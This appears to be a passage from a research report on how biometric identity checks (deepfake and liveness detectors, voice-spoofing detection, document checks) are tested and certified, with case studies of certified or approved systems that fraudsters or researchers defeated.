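Fontana and colleagues ran more than 600 simulations with four models and eight training strategies. The average scores on future fakes were between 0.47 and 0.57, so the detectors were close to guessing. They propose that every generator leaves its own signature, and that learning one signature doesn't help with the next. Their data can't quite establish this, because the earliest dataset contains face-swap videos, while the latest contains synthetic pictures of subjects such as animals and vehicles. A detector could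 fail on those pictures because the subject had changed, regardless of the generator's signature.

A larger detector got much better results from old training data. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained 0.03% of a general-purpose image model's parameters, using only a dataset from 2019. They tested the detector on 14 datasets released between 2019 and 2025. The average AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the starting model. Scores did not fall steadily as the datasets got newer, and some datasets from 2024 were easier than some from 2019. A detector they trained only on a 2025 dataset did poorly on several older ones.

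The training data may explain part of this success. Every fake in the 2019 collection has a genuine original with the same background, so a detector can't tell them apart by irrelevant differences and has to learn the traces that manipulation leaves. Yermakov and colleagues tested this by training detectors on 20 datasets with such pairs and 20 without. The detectors trained on pairs did better on other datasets.

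Some cues therefore carry over from one generator to the next, and newer fakes aren't always harder to detect. But all three versions of the detector had their lowest score, just under 0.8, on a dataset from 2025. An attacker who can choose among generators will look for ones that the detector handles poorly, so the average score over 14 datasets understates the risk.

None of these scores is an attack success rate, because AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold and a bank uses only one. When Miyachi and Uys ran their April 2026 detector on videos from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, its AUC was 0.82, slightly above the best commercial score from 2024. At the threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine clips, it missed 76% of the fakes.

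### Unfamiliar masks and identity documents

Physical attacks change too, often without the use of a generator. Liveness detectors do significantly worse on unfamiliar attack types, cameras and surroundings, according to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026).

Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested five published detectors on a type of printed fabric mask that they believe nobody had studied before. The detectors had learned from older public datasets and were not retrained for the test, which used 3,760 genuine images and about 51,000 images of the masks. The equal error rate ranged from about 2% to 28%. For one detector, the standard deviation of the results across four choices of training data was larger than their average.

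All five detectors had performed well in earlier studies, so a buyer could not have predicted this difference from their published scores. The best detector hardly needed an update to handle the new mask, but a bank using the worst would have become seriously vulnerable without any change to its software.

Public data may be an even poorer guide for identity documents. Researchers can't simply publish thousands of real passports, and a clean specimen differs from a card carried for years and photographed in bad light. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* calls this difference between public datasets and actual use the "Reality Gap". A cue that works on a flat, high-resolution scan may not work on a phone picture. AI editing of faces and text has also weakened some of the cues many detectors once relied on, which were traces left in an image by editing or re-photographing.

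The survey includes a test of publicly available models on synthetic identity cards they had not seen before. Even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the attacks at settings that favoured security. This is good evidence that public models don't generalise well to unfamiliar cards, but it doesn't give the error rate of a bank's own document check. Microblink's commercial system, for instance, accepted only 0.88% of the fraudulent documents in the 2025 DHS rally. Synthetic cards from a research project may also differ from the forgeries criminals submit, so results on them could make a system look better or worse than it is.

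### What updates can and can't fix

A detector doesn't have to recognise every future fake if its vendor can retrain it quickly. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, a company that builds its detector from the results of a continuous competition. Some participants earn rewards for making fakes, and others for submitting detectors that catch them. The researchers ran three dated versions of the detector on the same test sets of fakes from recent generators, together with genuine media, and measured these AUCs:

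| Version | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

BitMind had not trained the November version on any of these generators, so its scores, which were much better than chance, show how well a frozen detector works on new ones. BitMind had trained the later versions on other fakes from the same families of generators, so their higher scores show the benefit of updating the detector rather than an ability to detect fakes from unfamiliar generators. The detector's design may also have changed between versions, and the study doesn't separate that effect from the effect of newer training data.

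The researchers also ran the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months after its release. It caught 92% of about 16,000 images and 80% of about 17,000 videos, and the rates changed little over the three weeks of the test. These results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own product and may already have trained it on output from many of the same generators. The test included no genuine media, so it doesn't show how many genuine users the detector would reject at the same threshold. Three weeks is also too short to show much of a decline in detection rates as generators improve.

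Updating a detector on new fakes can make it worse at catching older ones. Fontana and colleagues found that adding new data to an existing detector was up to 155 times faster than retraining it on everything, and for each of their four models, the best of these quick updates scored 0.02 to 0.03 below full retraining. But after a simple update that used only the newest data, one model scored about 0.6, compared with 0.87 after full retraining. Fraudsters can return to an old method at any time, so a detector that no longer catches it reliably is less safe than before the update.

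An update can also improve protection while making the score less relevant, because a laboratory's rate applies to the version it tested. ISO/IEC's warning about slight changes covers improvements as well as mistakes. A bank that updates every month may be well protected but have no current measurement to prove it. If it never updates, its score remains valid for the old attacks, which fraudsters may have stopped using.

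### Online clips and faces captured by an app

Most of the deepfake evidence comes from detectors that judge a finished clip, which a website may have compressed several times. These detectors can't prompt the speaker to turn their head. A liveness system can guide the user's face into position, request an action, examine the device and request another attempt. But its attackers may own the phone and can practise against the app.

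Results for one kind of system therefore don't transfer directly to the other. A detector that fails on social media clips might do well on uncompressed selfies from a known camera, and a liveness system that uses a depth sensor would have nothing to measure in an online clip. Biometric Update reported that the liveness products in the DHS rally varied widely, so being designed for identity checks doesn't by itself make a system safe.

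Controlling the capture means that better generators add less risk, but only while the control works. If a detector recognises tablet screens, a more realistic video on the same screen may not help the attacker. But an attacker who injects the video instead leaves no screen to detect, so realism matters again unless the app detects the injection.

Even without an attacker, an app controls the capture less than its designers might hope. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three phone models. Vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. When staff guided the capture in office lighting, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3% on every phone. With an app that took the picture automatically, four did, and in low light only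 one did. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether fakes succeeded more often in poor light. But a bank that relaxed its threshold to reject fewer genuine users could no longer rely on its old APCER, even if generators hadn't changed.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested a more active control against live face swaps. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 genuine and 72 using one of two face-swap programs. The face-swapped video entered through a virtual camera, so these were injection attacks. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed a series of actions in random order. The detector had not been trained on the output of either program. Its AUC was 0.878 for the still period and 0.988 for the average over the actions. The full system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four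 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

This supports the idea that controlling the capture can make up for a detector's unfamiliarity with a generator. Some of the improvement may come from having more video to average, because the still period was a single short segment. The experiment covered only six people and two programs, so it is better evidence for the approach than for any particular error rate. Better live generators could also reduce the advantage, so Firc and colleagues recommend retesting the actions as attack tools change.

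### Keeping a test current

Developers can train on any dataset they can download, and a detector scores better on data it was trained on than on unfamiliar data. Howard and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations of commercial systems need newly collected data or hidden datasets. Hiding the attacks stops vendors from preparing for those exact examples, but the attacks still go out of date as generators improve. Outsiders also can't judge whether hidden attacks were realistic, and a vendor whose product fails may learn little about what to fix.

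Testers can track how a detector's performance changes as generators improve by scoring it against generators by release date. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date. Researchers train a detector on output from the older generators, test it on output from the newer ones, and check that it still recognises output from the older ones. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a similar approach for forensic examiners, who would also reassess their tools periodically and repeat earlier tests after each software update.

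A generator's release date is only a rough guide to when fraudsters use it, since they may adopt it years later or not at all. Fontana and colleagues had to assume a mix of old and new fakes for their simulations, and chose each dataset half as often as the next newer one. A bank estimating its present risk needs evidence about the actual mix, which a benchmark can't supply.

Shorter certificates limit how old a score can get. If the success rate of the best available attack started at 1% and doubled every year, it would reach 8% by the end of a three-year certificate like FIDO's but only 2% by the end of a one-year certificate. With one-year certificates, vendors would need three times as many tests, which would be hardest on small companies. More frequent testing also helps only if laboratories add new attacks, because a laboratory that repeats its old list can get the same score every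 year while the real risk rises.

Competitions like BitMind's respond much faster, because participants earn more when their fakes fool current detectors and the organisers refresh the challenges about every four hours. But the programme pays people to make fakes that evade detection, and it has published more than 50,000 such images from 78 participants, which may help attackers as well as defenders. Participants also make whatever earns the reward, while fraudsters may prefer something cheaper or easier to use. The share of these fakes that fool a detector is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real frauds that would succeed.

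Any programme that refreshes its attacks makes its results harder to compare from year to year. This affects ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, and it will affect the DHS rally too. DHS plans recurring tests and tougher datasets for a third rally, as reported by Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. Imagine that a product has an APCER of 5% in one year and 8% in the next, and that the organisers also run each version of the software on the other year's attacks:

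| | First year's attacks | Second year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First year's software | 5% | 16% |
| Second year's software | 2% | 8% |

The vendor at least halved the product's error rate on both sets of attacks, but the attacks improved even more, so the two published scores, 5% and 8%, wrongly suggest that the product got worse. A bank that installed the update would be less well protected against current attacks than it had been against those of a year earlier, though twice as well protected as a bank that kept the old software.

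To fill in the whole table, organisers need a working copy of the previous year's software. A vendor may refuse to provide one, and a product that runs on the vendor's servers is hard to preserve. The organisers also have to keep the old attacks secret and usable, but masks wear out and each new test gives vendors another chance to learn about the attacks. Reusing only a small sample would save money but leave more uncertainty. If none of 50 repeated attacks of one species succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would still be about 6%.

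## What repeated voice-spoofing tests show

Since 2015, researchers have run five public challenges, called ASVspoof, in detecting fake speech. "ASV" stands for automatic speaker verification, which means using software to check whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The organisers introduced new attacks over the years, but they also changed the recordings, the rules and the scoring.

### Matching a voice over a telephone line

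Ana's voiceprint is a list of numbers. When someone calls as Ana, the bank's software converts the caller's speech into another list and compares the two. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a verifier that treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if both arrows point the same way. The verifier adjusts this score using comparisons with other speakers and accepts the caller if the adjusted score is above a threshold.

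This verifier accepted about 5% of strangers and rejected about 5% of the right people at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. Its error rates were much higher when strangers used fake speech imitating the right person. A verifier measures how closely a voice resembles the right person's, so a better clone gets a better score. The bank therefore needs a separate detector to judge whether the speech is genuine.

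A telephone call gives that detector only audio, without the video or device checks that a camera session in an app can provide. Traditional telephone audio has 8,000 samples per second, so it can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. The best audio in ASVspoof 5 has double the sampling rate and frequency range. Telephone compression removes more detail, possibly including traces left by a generator. It also distorts genuine voices, so the detector can't treat distortion as a sign of fraud.

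Detection also depends on how the spoofed audio reaches the system. A recording played through a loudspeaker picks up traces of the loudspeaker and the room. In ASVspoof 5's telephone task, the attacker is assumed to feed synthetic speech straight into the line, which leaves no such traces. Voice researchers often call their detectors PAD systems, but the detectors in this task detect injection attacks.

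### Equal error rate and cost

Most voice researchers report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine speech rejected equals the share of fakes accepted. The EER makes it easy to rank detectors, but a bank has no particular reason to use that threshold, and the measure doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

The ASVspoof 5 organisers therefore ranked detectors by cost. They assumed that one utterance in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech:

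cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted

The 1.9 is (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a detector with a higher cost is worse than none.

The main measure was the minimum cost, the cost at the best possible threshold. The organisers could find that threshold only because they knew which recordings were fake. They also calculated the actual cost, at a threshold fixed in advance, and this changed the ranking completely. The detector with the lowest minimum cost, 0.075, had an actual cost of 1.00. Several leading teams had scaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so every score was above the fixed threshold of about −0.64 and their detectors accepted every fake.

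Rescaling the scores could fix this without changing the detector's ranking. The organisers encouraged teams to do so but didn't require it. A bank that installed the winning detector with the organisers' threshold would have had no protection. The third-placed team's detector, with a minimum cost of 0.094 and an actual cost of 0.138, would have protected it much better.

### Scoring the detector and verifier together

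A fake that sounds nothing like Ana may get past the detector but fail the voice match, so the detector's miss does little harm. Tandem measures therefore score the detector together with the verifier, much as IAPAR does for a face system. They cover three kinds of speaker: the right person, a stranger using their own voice, and an attacker using fake speech.

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) combines the errors for all three kinds of speaker. In ASVspoof, the organisers calculate it with the same verifier for every team, so differences in the score come from the detectors. The tandem equal error rate (t-EER) is the error rate at the detector and verifier thresholds where all three kinds of speaker have the same error rate.

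In its telephone task, ASVspoof 5 used a newer measure, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which also works for systems that make both decisions in a single step:

a-DCF = 1.58 × share of right people rejected + 0.16 × share of strangers accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

The organisers gave a low weight to strangers using their own voices because they assumed that such callers make only about 1% of attempts, compared with 5% for fakes. A bank with a different mix of callers would need different weights.

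The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Among teams that used only the challenge's data, the second-placed team on a-DCF scored 0.295 and the third-placed team scored 0.317. The third-placed team did better on t-EER, with 7.5% against 9.6%.

### From 2015 to ASVspoof 5

| Edition | Fake speech | What teams had to do | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted voices | Detect fakes | EER |
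| 2017 | Replayed recordings | Detect fakes | EER |
| 2019 | Synthetic, converted and replayed speech | Detect fakes that threaten a given verifier | t-DCF |
| 2021 | The same classes, plus deepfakes shared online | Three separate tasks | t-DCF and EER |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Newer synthetic and converted voices, some altered to mislead a detector or verifier | Detect fakes, or build a complete verifier that resists them | Minimum cost and a-DCF |

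Voice conversion software makes one person's speech sound like someone else's. The first two ASVspoof challenges left out the verifier to keep the task simple and attract more teams, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). The 2019 edition added it, and *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) explains that methods for calibrating a two-way decision no longer suited a system with three possible outcomes. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that some ASVspoof results could not be reproduced, so the best score in any one year should be treated with caution. In 2021 the organisers ran separate tasks for fake speech over communication networks, replayed speech and online deepfakes, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

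ASVspoof 5 changed the recordings most. Earlier editions recorded about 100 speakers in a soundproofed studio, while the new source collection has more than 4,000 people recorded on many kinds of equipment. Challenge contributors made the fakes and tuned them against stand-in detectors and a stand-in verifier. In earlier editions, the organisers had only checked that fakes could fool a verifier. None of the 16 types of attack in the final test appeared in the training data.

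Teams could enter under closed rules, which restricted them to the challenge's own training data, or open rules, which also allowed outside data and models pre-trained on large amounts of speech:

| ASVspoof 5 | Best baseline | Best closed entry | Best open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, EER | 29.1% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Detector alone, minimum cost | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Detector and verifier, minimum a-DCF | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

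The organisers provided two baseline detectors for comparison. Both used designs that had worked well on earlier ASVspoof data, but their EERs were now 29% and 36%. In the telephone task, adding the better one to a verifier reduced the a-DCF only from 0.687 to 0.681.

The organisers suggest that more advanced attacks and lower-quality recordings both contributed to the baselines' poor results. Since both changed at once, the scores don't measure how much each contributed, and they aren't enough to conclude that generators have improved faster than detectors. The organisers could separate the two effects by testing the old designs on new attacks made from studio recordings, and on old attacks made from the new recordings.

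The rules alone can also change scores substantially. On the same test recordings, one team had an EER of 26.2% under the closed rules and 3.4% under the open rules. The team may have changed more than its training data, but most of the best open entries used pre-trained speech models. If the closed rules had applied one year and the open rules the next, the best EER would have fallen from 8.6% to 2.6% with no change in the attacks. A simple graph of winning scores since 2015 would mix all these effects.

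Even within one edition, the EER combines all the attack species. If each of the 16 species supplied the same number of fakes, a detector that accepted 2.6% of them overall might accept 41% of one species and none of the others. The test's 542,086 fake utterances make the overall rate very precise, but they represent only 16 species. During the first phase, teams could also submit up to four times a day and see their results on part of the final test, so that test wasn't fully blind for the best detectors.

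Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in their later review, *ASVspoof 5*, that many of the 53 teams' systems did well but that performance fell on deliberately misleading fakes and some kinds of compressed audio. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (June 2026) still calls ASVspoof 5 the latest edition. Researchers who use it now are testing against fakes at least two years old.

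### Speech from outside the challenge

The organisers published the data and answers after each of the early challenges, so researchers can tune their detectors to them. Recordings from elsewhere are a better test of whether a detector works more generally.

The In-the-Wild study of 2022 collected genuine and fake clips of public figures from the internet. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data did much worse on these clips. Chandra and colleagues later found a similar problem with audio clips from 2024.

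Several newer tests try to reproduce the conditions that cause these failures. *AT-ADD* (2026) is the plan for a challenge that combines fakes from recent generators absent from the training data with genuine speech recorded in various languages and places and on various devices. This variety matters because a detector trained only on studio recordings may mistake genuine speech from a cheap microphone for a fake. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a test of more than 100,000 utterances that had undergone the kinds of processing common in ordinary media. The organisers told teams that the test covered four languages, but didn't disclose the regional dialects.

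Two other benchmarks cover gaps in the English-language ASVspoof data. *ML-ITW* (2026) uses multilingual speech from outside the laboratory, and *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tests detectors against speech synthesis and voice conversion from the era of large language models. *VoxENES 2026* cites a system that holds a spoken conversation in real time with a personalised cloned voice. A detector's score on finished clips is less informative about an attacker who can answer a bank's questions live.

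These tests are closer to what a bank faces now than the older ASVspoof data. But if a detector does badly on speech that combines a new generator, a new language and unfamiliar processing, its score won't show which of the three caused the errors.

### Certification for voice products

Voice products can also be certified. The FIDO Alliance includes voice in its programme for the biometric components of login devices, but its programme for remote identity checks covers only faces. The voice test is therefore better suited to a phone or other device that recognises its owner than to a bank's telephone line.

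FIDO's Level B includes passphrases spliced together from other speech, recordings made with better equipment, and cheap, readily available synthesisers that learn a voice from short samples. More sophisticated synthesisers are in Level C, which the certification tests leave out.

As with deepfake videos, a certificate doesn't prove that anyone tested a cloned voice. FIDO counts each make or model of recorder and loudspeaker as a separate species, so all six Level A species could be ordinary recordings played on different equipment. The eight Level B species could include a synthesiser, but FIDO doesn't require one. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight to the product's technology, so a sensible laboratory would probably include synthetic speech.

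| | ASVspoof 5 detection task | FIDO voice test |
|---|---|---|
| What gets tested | A research system's scores for audio files | A finished product |
| Attacks | 542,086 fake utterances from 16 species | 2,100 attacks from 14 species |
| Threshold | Best one, chosen afterwards for the main score | Vendor's choice, fixed beforehand |
| Main result | Ranking with error rates and costs | Pass or fail |

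ASVspoof covers far more speakers and fakes than FIDO's test, and publishes scores that other researchers can examine. FIDO's test, however, shows whether a product works at the threshold its vendor chose. The ASVspoof detector with an actual cost of 1.00 would have failed a test like FIDO's unless its developers had corrected the threshold first. A bank would want both kinds of evidence, along with a test over its own telephone system.

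FIDO's requirements don't give the number of voice products that have taken the test. Demand from US federal agencies is likely to be low because the government's guidelines rule out voice matching.

### What NIST and the banks have decided

NIST spent nearly four years on its July 2025 identity guidelines and received almost 6,000 comments. In the volume on authentication, NIST writes that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It lists this rule among the requirements for detecting presentation attacks, without giving a reason specific to voice.

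NIST excludes voice even though it never lets agencies rely on a biometric alone. An agency may use a face or fingerprint only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key, and must always offer an alternative.

The ban applies to comparing voices for authentication. It doesn't mention software that only detects synthetic speech, so an agency could presumably still use such software to decide which calls need more checks. NIST also restricts sending authentication codes over the public telephone network, so an agency that switched from voice matching to these codes would have to assess their risk and plan how to replace them.

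In 2023 Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, asked six large banks what they were doing about deepfake voices, as Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told regulators and bank executives in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint, according to Fortune (2025). His objection to institutions that would move a lot of money based on a voiceprint is reasonable, but "fully defeated" is too strong for the ASVspoof results, in which some detectors caught most of the fakes. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that banks were reconsidering how far they could rely on biometrics.

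Many institutions have kept voice matching. Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group, still offered it in July 2026. AIB, an Irish bank, tells customers in its *Voice ID FAQs* that nobody can write down or guess a voiceprint, and that the system can help detect impersonation. The first claim is true, but a fraudster can copy the voice instead. Tax agencies use voice matching too. The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling callers in January 2026, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026), and New Zealand's Inland Revenue requires voice matching for some telephone self-service.

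These institutions rely on voice to different degrees. Wells Fargo told KQED that customers must combine its voice check with other identity checks. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* page presents the service as a way to avoid using a password.

### Voice as one signal among several

Whether voice adds security depends on how a bank combines it with other checks. Suppose a fraudster has a 20% chance of passing the voice check and a 5% chance of knowing the password, and that the two are independent. If the bank requires both, the fraudster's chance of success is 1%:

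0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

If either is enough, the chance is 24%:

1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.24

In the second case, adding the voice check makes the account much less secure than using the password alone. Real checks also aren't fully independent, because a fraudster who researches a victim to find recordings may also find their personal details.

False alarms are the other argument for keeping voice as one signal. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its detector matches the best one in ASVspoof 5, which had an EER of 2.6%. At the equal-error threshold, it would catch about 97 of the fakes but also flag about 2,600 genuine callers, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false. If an accepted fake costs ten times as much as a rejected customer, as the organisers assume, using the detector would more than double the bank's losses.

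Suppose instead that an alarm led only to an extra check, which stopped the fraudsters and cost a tenth as much as rejecting a genuine caller. The detector would then reduce the bank's total cost by about 70%. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes banks exploring this kind of arrangement, in which a synthetic-speech detector is one layer of a wider system that monitors fraud and protects high-risk transactions such as wire transfers. In 2023 Biometric Update reported a similar recommendation from the security company HID Global, to combine liveness checks with signals such as the caller's location.

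These arguments support a synthetic-speech detector more strongly than a voiceprint. A detector can flag a call as suspicious without confirming the caller's identity, whereas a voice match may lead staff to relax other checks. A bank could measure what its voice match adds by running it for some months without letting it affect any decision, then counting the frauds that it would have stopped and the other checks missed.

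## Certified and approved systems that failed

Banks and regulators sometimes learn that an identity check is weak only after somebody has beaten it. Such a failure doesn't necessarily discredit the laboratory that tested the product or the authority that approved it, because a fraud can succeed against a certified system even when every figure in the test report is correct.

### Five explanations for a failure

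| What happened | What it implies about the earlier test |
|---|---|
| An attack that the test covered succeeded | The result may have been wrong |
| An attack outside the test's scope succeeded | The result may be right, but it doesn't apply to this attack |
| The vendor or operator had changed the version or a setting | The result belonged to a different configuration |
| The connection between the product and the rest of the service was weak | The laboratory tested the product but not the whole service |
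| The fraud needed no false face or voice | The result has no bearing on the fraud |

Only the first row casts doubt on the test, and even there a single successful attack proves little. Suppose a product stopped all 150 printed photographs in its test. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is then 2.0%. If the true rate is 2%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts with the same species has a 33% chance of getting through at least once. The chance of five or more successes in 20 is only about one in 26,000, so that result would be much harder to explain. Either the original result was wrong, or something had changed, such as the software or the quality of the photographs.

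"Approved" can also mean two things. A laboratory that certifies a liveness check has normally attacked it, but a regulator may approve a method, such as identification by video, for every company that follows certain rules, without attacking any company's product. The regulator's approval can therefore turn out to be a mistake even if no laboratory made an error.

### Video identification in Germany

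Germans can prove their identity through Video-Ident, a video session in which they show their face and an identity document to the camera and an employee or software examines both. Tschirsich (2022), in *Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident*, lists the authorities that had accepted the method. BaFin, the financial regulator, decided in 2014 that a video session counts as meeting the customer in person. The Federal Network Agency accepted it in 2018 for people applying for the qualified certificates used for legally binding electronic signatures. In 2019 gematik, the organisation responsible for the health system's digital infrastructure, allowed health insurers to use a fully automated version.

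Tschirsich is a security researcher with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. He attacked several providers' services unannounced, with the consent of the people he impersonated. *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), the club's announcement, puts the number of services at six. Every attempt succeeded, and no operator noticed, even where Tschirsich had warned the people responsible about this kind of attack. He created qualified signatures under false identities and opened a test person's electronic health record, which contained prescriptions, diagnoses and sick notes. At the time, 29 of the 30 largest public health insurers offered Video-Ident for opening such a record. The other insurer skipped the legally required identification.

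The attack manipulated the image of the document, not the applicant's face, so even a perfect liveness check would have made no difference. A certificate under Part 3 of ISO/IEC 30107 would not have covered the attack, and because the club didn't name the services, it isn't known whether any of them held one. The failure lay in the authorities' approval of the method, which assumed that examiners could recognise a genuine document on video.

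The authorities had reason to doubt that assumption. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had commissioned a university study in which researchers defeated the document check in 2017. The Federal Office concluded that Video-Ident didn't withstand even a moderate attack potential.

Tschirsich rated his own attack one level lower, at Enhanced Basic. The attack took one to two weeks, relied on public information and needed only cheap consumer electronics. The Federal Office requires a method to resist Enhanced Basic attacks for normal assurance and Moderate attacks for substantial assurance, so by this rating Video-Ident provided neither. Tschirsich assumed that the attack required an expert because nobody had shown that a beginner could do it, a choice that counters any temptation to make his own attack look easy.

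The federal government had defended Video-Ident in 2019 by saying it knew of no concrete case of fraud using manipulated video. The demonstration greatly weakened this argument. In one case, nobody raised an alarm even though the provider's own recording contained visible flaws. If operators can't recognise an attack, they will have no incidents to report, whether or not fraudsters are using it.

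gematik responded within days by banning Video-Ident from its infrastructure until further notice. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected that this was a blanket ban without warning. It argued that gematik should have approached the providers under suspicion, and it wanted those without security flaws readmitted at once. There is something to this. Even if Tschirsich had chosen six providers at random, six successes out of six would leave a 95% lower bound of about 61% on the share of providers with the weakness, so a sizeable minority could have been sound. But gematik had no quick way to tell which ones, and about 73 million people were entitled to the kind of health record at stake. A temporary ban on all of them was reasonable.

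Video-Ident soon returned to part of the health system. The provider Nect (2022) announced in December 2022 that people could again use its automated process to register with their insurers' online branches. German authorities approved a further evaluation phase for qualified certificates at the end of 2023, according to heise online's *BSI and ANSSI warn against VideoIdent for the EU digital wallet*. The Federal Office and ANSSI, its French counterpart, have since described video-based identification as "fundamentally susceptible to repeatable, scalable and invisible attacks". They want a common European approach to testing and certifying it.

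A 2024 draft of the rules for banks added raised and embossed parts of the document to the security features under consideration. Bitkom (2024) objected that nobody can check by video how a card feels, and that the Federal Office had acknowledged this. The objection is correct, but it also supports the critics' case against video checks.

Outside bodies still certify these services. TÜV NORD CERT (2025) certified that WebID's Video-Ident service meets the European Union's requirements for establishing a person's identity. The certificate runs from September 2025 to September 2027. Because the club did not name its targets, nobody can use its results to judge this certificate.

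### A product that had passed a presentation test

The closest match between a laboratory result and a later failure comes from *Seeing is Living?* (2022), in which Li, Wang and colleagues attacked commercial liveness services from six large Chinese vendors and several vendors elsewhere. They assumed an attacker with one photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge of the product. According to the paper, one German vendor had passed tests against Level A and Level B attacks under ISO 30107-3. Synthetic video succeeded 84% of the time against that vendor's basic service and 82% of the time against a version that asks the user to perform actions.

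These figures don't contradict the vendor's test. The researchers sent their videos to the service as data, without using a camera, so these were injection attacks, which the standard doesn't cover. When they tried ordinary presentation attacks on commercial services for comparison, they had very little success.

Li and colleagues replaced the vendors' names with codes, so an outsider can't find out which laboratory ran the test, or whether the researchers attacked the version the laboratory tested at the same threshold. The levels use the same letters as the FIDO Alliance's, but even a pass under FIDO's later rules on deepfakes wouldn't have answered the researchers' question, because those tests don't include injection.

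These success rates mean little without the share of genuine users the services accepted. In the tests on still images, one vendor's service accepted 78% of one class of fakes but only 68% of genuine pictures, and another's accepted 56% and 42%, respectively. The genuine pictures came from a public collection of social media images, so the services would probably reject a smaller share of selfies that customers took in a proper app.

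The researchers also attacked four Chinese apps, belonging to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's public services. Five volunteers opened accounts and allowed the team to attack those accounts. All four apps failed, and the least popular of them had about 15 million users or downloads. If developers buy a liveness service that accepts synthetic video, their app will accept it too, even if they make no mistakes in connecting the two.

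The vendors acknowledged the findings, and one announced that it had joined a project on detecting deepfakes. Li and colleagues don't report retesting the German product after the disclosure, so the 84% and 82% are its error rates when they attacked it and may not be its current ones.

### Weaknesses between the phone and the server

In many apps, the phone captures the face and a server makes the decision. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) points out that earlier security research on these systems focused on whether attackers could fool the learning models, and much less on the design of the procedure around the models.

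*Living a Lie* (2024) examines that procedure in 18 software libraries that app developers use to add face recognition. More than half had security problems, mostly related to the liveness check, which attackers could exploit cheaply without deepfakes or other synthetic media. The researchers then scanned 18,096 apps from one app market and found known face recognition libraries in 802 of them. Those 802 apps had more than 100 million downloads in total, and about 40% of them, or roughly 320, were affected.

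This study is the clearest example of failure through integration, although the app developers weren't always to blame. Many of the problems came from how the library vendors had designed the exchange between phone and server, so a developer could follow a vendor's instructions and still build an insecure app. The libraries' certification status is unknown, so the study isn't evidence that certified products failed. Certification might not have helped, because a presentation test doesn't examine the exchange between phone and server.

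The figure of 320 apps is an estimate of how many products were exposed, not a count of frauds. Some of those apps may have had other controls that would have stopped an attacker.

### Prosecutions and arrests

Criminal cases involve real losses, but police and prosecutors have little reason to record which version of a liveness check a suspect defeated. *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (South China Morning Post, 2021) described a prosecution in Shanghai. A group had passed the face check on a government-run platform by injecting synthetic video, and its shell company then issued false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan, about $76 million. The tax lost would have been smaller. Two people faced charges, and prosecutors said they had been operating since 2018.

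It is not known whether the platform was certified, and the newspaper's account comes from prosecutors and a suspect rather than the tax authority. A certificate under Part 3 would not have covered the attack in any case.

In May 2025, Brazil's federal police acted against a group accused of taking over accounts on gov.br, the government's portal for digital services. Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no GOV.BR* reports five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. According to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025), the group got false faces past the liveness check, obtained money owed to other people, and had loans approved in their names through the social security app. The newspaper also mentions an October 2024 police operation in Brasília against a gang that specialised in breaking into bank accounts.

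The certification status of the gov.br check is unknown as well. To classify the case, an investigator would also need to know whether the fraudsters presented the false faces to the camera or bypassed it. Either method could produce the same frauds, but only an attack in front of the camera could cast doubt on a presentation test.

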